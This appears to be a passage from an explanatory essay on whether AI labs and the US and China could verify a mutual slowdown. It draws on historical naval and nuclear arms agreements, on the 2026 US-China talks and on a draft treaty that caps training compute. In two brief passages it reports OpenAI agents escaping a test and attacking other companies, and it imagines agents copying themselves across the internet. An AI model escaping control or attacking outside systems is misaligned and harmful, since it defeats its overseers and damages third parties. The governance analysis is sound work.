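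Rivals would then have to trust the auditor's judgement. This is easiest when the question has a clear answer, such as whether a number is above 15. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A rival told only that Anthropic was "probably" complying might want to see why.

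Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let legislators see the evidence without publishing it. But each additional person with access could leak it or become a target for spies, and an auditor that worked at every lab would be an especially valuable target. Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

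### How good do the checks have to be?

Checks need to catch only enough breaches to make cheating not worth the risk. In Gan's model of two countries, cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from the deal.

The repeated contest over 100 gives an idea of how much monitoring a deal needs. A side that cheats nets 46.4 a year instead of 40 until the other side notices, and 25 a year after that. If it gives next year's income 90 percent of the weight of this year's, it does better to keep the deal when the chance of being caught is at least about 5 percent a year. That minimum rises to about 17 percent if the weight is 72 percent, and to about 43 percent if the weight is 50 percent. These figures assume that cheating does not win the race for good before anyone notices.

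A lab would also have to break its promise by a fairly large amount to gain much. Suppose it has agreed to use 8 units of research compute a month, and the next generation of models needs 96 units, or 12 months' work at that rate. If auditors can measure compute only to within 10 percent, the lab could secretly use 8.8 units a month and finish about a month early. To finish four months early, it would have to use 12 units a month, exceeding its limit by five times the auditors' margin of error.

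The argument is weaker for research that needs little compute. In the same example, an idea that halved the compute required would save 48 units, and a small team might find it with far fewer chips than auditors were looking for. The checks Baker and colleagues describe apply to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Cotra points out that researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so limiting research compute would slow this kind of progress too, though perhaps by less.

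Imprecise measurement also makes it harder to build trust through small cuts. The first quarterly step in the earlier schedule took Lab A from 12 units to 11, a cut of about 8 percent. Auditors with a 10 percent margin of error could not confirm that cut, though they could easily confirm a cut of a third. Labs might therefore have to take fewer, larger steps, and accept more risk at each one, until their auditors could measure more precisely.

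## Could the United States and China match each other's restraint?

No court can order the United States or China to hand over its records, as a court can with an American AI company. Governments had the same problem with battleships and nuclear missiles, and they sometimes held back together anyway.

### Churchill's naval holiday

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead over Germany in modern battleships, but would build fewer if Germany did. Churchill expected Germany to start three battleships in 1913 and Britain to start five in response. If both took a "holiday" that year and started none, Germany would save more than £6 million and face five fewer British battleships.

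Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and in May the German parliament voted for a larger fleet. Churchill tried again in October 1913, offering to delay four British ships by twelve months if Germany delayed two. German officials objected that the shipyards would have to lay off workers and build the missing ships later. Many Germans also suspected that Britain wanted to keep its lead for less money. Both countries kept building until they went to war in 1914.

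Churchill's offer had the details that the AI leaders' statements of September 2026 lacked. It gave the number of ships and the length of the delay, and each side would have known if the other had started building a battleship. But Germany was building its fleet to weaken Britain's position at sea, and a proportional cut would have left that position as strong as before.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

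After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began expensive new battleship programmes. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the three countries scrap or cancel 66 large warships, most of which he named. The treaty that they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 limited each navy's total tonnage:

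| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The five countries also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building new battleships for ten years. Hughes had based the ratios on the ships each navy already had or was building, so no country could gain by exaggerating its plans.

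Japan had wanted its fleet to have 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. It accepted 60 after the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer close to home. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew the negotiators could accept 60.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. The bigger problem was cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have, so the five navies started dozens, many at or near the maximum size. Britain and the United States failed to agree on a limit on numbers in 1927, and did not settle on one with Japan until 1930. By then many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and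 the treaty lapsed two years later.

The limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years, which would be a long time in AI. But a similar treaty that limited only the size of training runs would probably push the United States and China to compete by developing better algorithms, as the navies competed by building cruisers.

### Inspectors at the missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided an argument over ratios by setting the limit at zero. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the 846 destroyed by the United States, but neither country had to accept permanently having fewer of these missiles than the other. A total ban was also easier to check than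 a limit of, say, 500 missiles, because finding a single banned missile would prove a breach.

Inspectors visited missile bases, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

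In its June 2026 essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic mentioned the INF Treaty and warned that systems for checking such agreements had taken decades to build, and "we don't have that long", according to Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It added that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly carried on during a pause might take the lead. Goldstein points out that Anthropic never mentions China when discussing how to manage this danger, and argues that a global pause is impossible without China.

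### Withdrawals without a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union moved much faster in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. Bush asked for a Soviet response but did not make these steps conditional on one. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, added further cuts in January 1992.

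By some estimates, the two sides withdrew as many as 17,000 weapons. The treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate. But neither side could check the 1991 withdrawals, and by 2004 American officials were saying that Russia had not fully kept its promises.

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a similar approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites its rival to respond in kind. The concession should be easy for the rival to see and small enough that the first side is not in danger if it gets nothing back. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to undo the gain and leaves the invitation open.

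Under a conditional pledge, nobody has to do anything until the others commit, but Osgood's first mover accepts a small loss to show that it is serious. The usual example is from June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded by announcing a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two countries agreed that month to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

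It is hard to tell how much the small steps achieved in either case. In 1963 the two sides had been discussing a test ban for years and had just come close to nuclear war over Cuba. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, Bush was worried about who would control its weapons, and neither army had much use for nuclear artillery any more. AI developers and their governments still expect to gain a great deal from the technology they would be holding back.

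### What Amodei proposed for China

The third and last step of Dario Amodei's September plan for pacing AI was coordination with authoritarian governments. He suggested possible agreements ranging from a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The narrow bans would be easiest to match. Neither country gains much by letting its AI help terrorists make a biological weapon, so each could promise to prevent this without worrying that the other would get ahead. But these bans would hardly slow the race. A speed limit would, but it would require each government to hold back the research most likely to decide who wins.

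Amodei also wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with China could begin before American companies had agreed on anything. But his plan depends on China more than this suggests. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei warns that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them, "creating significant national security risk".

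Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by six months. If the American companies worked at half speed and the Chinese ones did not slow down, China would catch up after a year. American AI would then be as capable as it would have been after six months at full speed, so the slowdown would have delayed it by six months. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, American companies cannot reduce the risk that far without a deal with China, however well they coordinate with each other.

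### The first replies

President Trump responded on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. He played down calls for his administration to slow AI, said the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). If winning is all that matters, the United States' lead is a reason for it not to slow down.

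China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied the next day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI, and that all parties should work together. He was responding to a question about an essay that called for China's cooperation but also warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. The essay urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

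The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of aggressively copying the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that the United States wanted a monopoly.

Even so, China did not reject the idea of international rules. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has called for a global framework for governing AI, and Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for a faster start on managing AI's security risks. But Berkowitz noted at the time that nobody in China was changing their mind about speed the way the American companies were.

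### A dialogue, a channel and a promise about weapons

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had focused on the incident channel in talks before the summit. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline. It was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use it, or what each would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that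 threatened national security.

A clear definition could make the channel useful. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked other companies, the victims could not immediately tell whether a person had ordered the attack. If similar agents reached Chinese networks, Chinese officials might mistake an accident for an American operation. A quick warning could prevent retaliation without requiring either country to slow down.

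The Trump administration soon made clear that it did not want the talks to lead to much more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. An international speed limit would probably count as global governance under almost any definition.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden two years earlier was narrower, covering only the use of nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the new promise will work. It would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which outsiders can count, because they cannot easily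 see whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or merely clicked "approve".

None of these agreements requires either country to give up any AI research. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the incident channel in his November essay and again called for both coordination with China and strict export controls.

### Would a slowdown preserve the American lead?

Chinese suspicion of Amodei's plan resembles German suspicion of Churchill's. If both countries slowed down by the same proportion, the United States would stay ahead, which Amodei openly wants. In a commentary on one of his earlier essays, Fudan University notes that his policy proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests.

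The United States already tries to slow China's AI by restricting chip sales, so if the two countries agreed to mutual restraint, China would be accepting further limits from a country that had already imposed some. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the wider competition between them has held back work on an international safety framework. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by Castillo and Chan, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while limiting its access to compute.

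The United States has access to much more compute than China. Goldstein writes that this is the main reason for the American lead in AI, but that the lead may not last because China is determined to catch up.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. Suppose, then, that the United States has 100 units and China has 10, and that they are considering three possible limits:

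| Rule | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No limit** | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| **Each cuts by half** | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| **Each gives up 5 units** | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| **Neither may exceed 40 units** | 40 | 10, free to grow to 40 | 4 to 1, then shrinking |

Halving both totals is like Churchill's offer, and China could object that it would stay behind while the agreement lasted. Cutting the same number of units from each total would be even worse for China. A common ceiling of 40 would treat both countries alike in the end, as the INF Treaty did, but only the United States would have to cut at first. If China doubled its compute every year, it would catch up in two years.

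*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and a co-author, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. The threat would make refusing a deal worse for China, but it could also confirm Chinese suspicions and encourage China to put even more effort into making its own chips, which would weaken later threats.

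The United States could instead offer something in return, as it did when Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922. It might sell China more chips for serving AI models to customers if China let inspectors check that nobody was using them for frontier research. This would add an exchange to the matched restraint and give China an immediate benefit. Amodei would presumably object, since he wants to keep export controls in place. Each chip sold would also reduce the American lead that lets companies slow down before any deal exists, so it would be safest to sell after the inspectors had arrived.

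China may also be pursuing a different goal. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's leaders expect to trail in AI models by a year or two, but hope to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster. On this account, they don't really believe in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or in recursive self-improvement.

If that is right, China would give up less than the United States by limiting frontier research, because it relies less on that research. American officials might then want limits on military uses too, just as the navies of the 1920s eventually had to limit cruisers. China would also see less need for the deal. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has little fear of the other side building it, and may question the motive behind an offer to stop.

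### A draft treaty with the same limits for everyone

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the same limits for every country. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Each could use its own intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance.

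The treaty would limit training by the total number of calculations it takes:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10²² operations** | No approval needed |
| **Between 10²² and 10²⁴** | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned |

These limits are strict. The draft cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training it again would use about four times the computation the ban allows. People could keep using existing models.

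The coalition would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring. By comparison, the INF Treaty's inspectors permanently monitored only one factory in each country.

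The treaty would also restrict some research, because developers could use better algorithms to get around a limit on training. This directly addresses the cruiser problem, but governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may work on. The draft argues that countries have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons before.

The proposal is unusually frank about its costs. It would:

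- give up some beneficial uses of more advanced AI
- surrender the American technological lead
- create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than the draft expects from the present race
- risk leaking secrets to inspectors
- impose losses on industry and financial markets.

The draft argues that these sacrifices are justified because a race to superintelligence would likely be more dangerous. It says many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and it argues that AI companies are not on track to prevent this. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that companies can solve the problem as they go, will see less reason to give up so much.

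The treaty would address China's complaint about being kept in second place, but only by requiring the United States to give up what Trump says matters most. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for long, either. The draft estimates that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next country would catch up in a couple of years if both paused. The coalition would therefore offer security and access to AI to countries that joined, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Outsiders would then be less of a problem than China was for the INF Treaty, provided the United States and China stayed united against any country that refused.

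Delay is also a problem for the treaty. Its drafters thought in late 2025 that it could prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

### Smaller agreements

Many observers expect something much more modest. Two days before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that there was an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The same month, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. The talks since then have supported this view, as the two governments have agreed on communication and military decisions but not on the pace of research.

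An incident channel may be the most the United States and China will accept, or it may be only a first step. The Cold War hotline came before most of the big arms treaties. But those treaties came when both governments wanted limits, and an incident channel does not make governments want them.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a pact that would set out shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in advance, and would not depend on trust. The two governments might agree, for example, that if AI agents in either country escaped and copied themselves across the internet, both would stop training similar models until they knew why. Neither would have to slow down today, so the pact might be easier to sign than a general limit on the pace of AI development.

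But it would only postpone the hardest questions. Each side would still have to find out whether a warning sign had appeared in the other's laboratories, and then check that the other had stopped. The country with the safer record might also refuse to pause over a mistake by its rival, unless it believed that its own models could go wrong in the same way.

### Could one side go first?

Anthropic announced two small steps on 30 November, and appears to be the first frontier developer to slow model development voluntarily since the September statements. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s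 ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

These steps fit part of Osgood's plan because they are small and Anthropic announced them publicly, without waiting for anyone else. If the American lead is six months, two weeks uses up about a thirteenth of it. But the steps bind only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google can carry on at full speed, so China has no reason to see the steps as American restraint. Chinese officials also can't check which model Anthropic's researchers are using.

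Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the two-week wait wholly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations of improvement to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, a two-week wait after each would add only 12 weeks.

China could take an American step seriously only if it covered every leading company and was visible from outside. Congress could impose the longer waiting period on all of them and let foreign observers see the auditors' reports. Lifland and colleagues likewise suggest that it may be best to start with American regulation and then try to extend it abroad, though their detailed plan had put the international agreement first.

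Lifland favours an immediate pause in AI research, which would be a much bigger first step. American negotiators would then seek an international slowdown, perhaps along the lines of the draft treaty. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China down in other ways.

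This goes well beyond what Osgood had in mind, because a pause would use up the American lead much faster than a two-week wait. If the lead were six months, negotiators would have less than six months to find out whether China was serious, and the talks that led to the INF Treaty took about six years. They would have longer if Chinese progress slowed without new American models to learn from. The United States would also have to tell a Chinese government negotiating in good faith from one playing for time.
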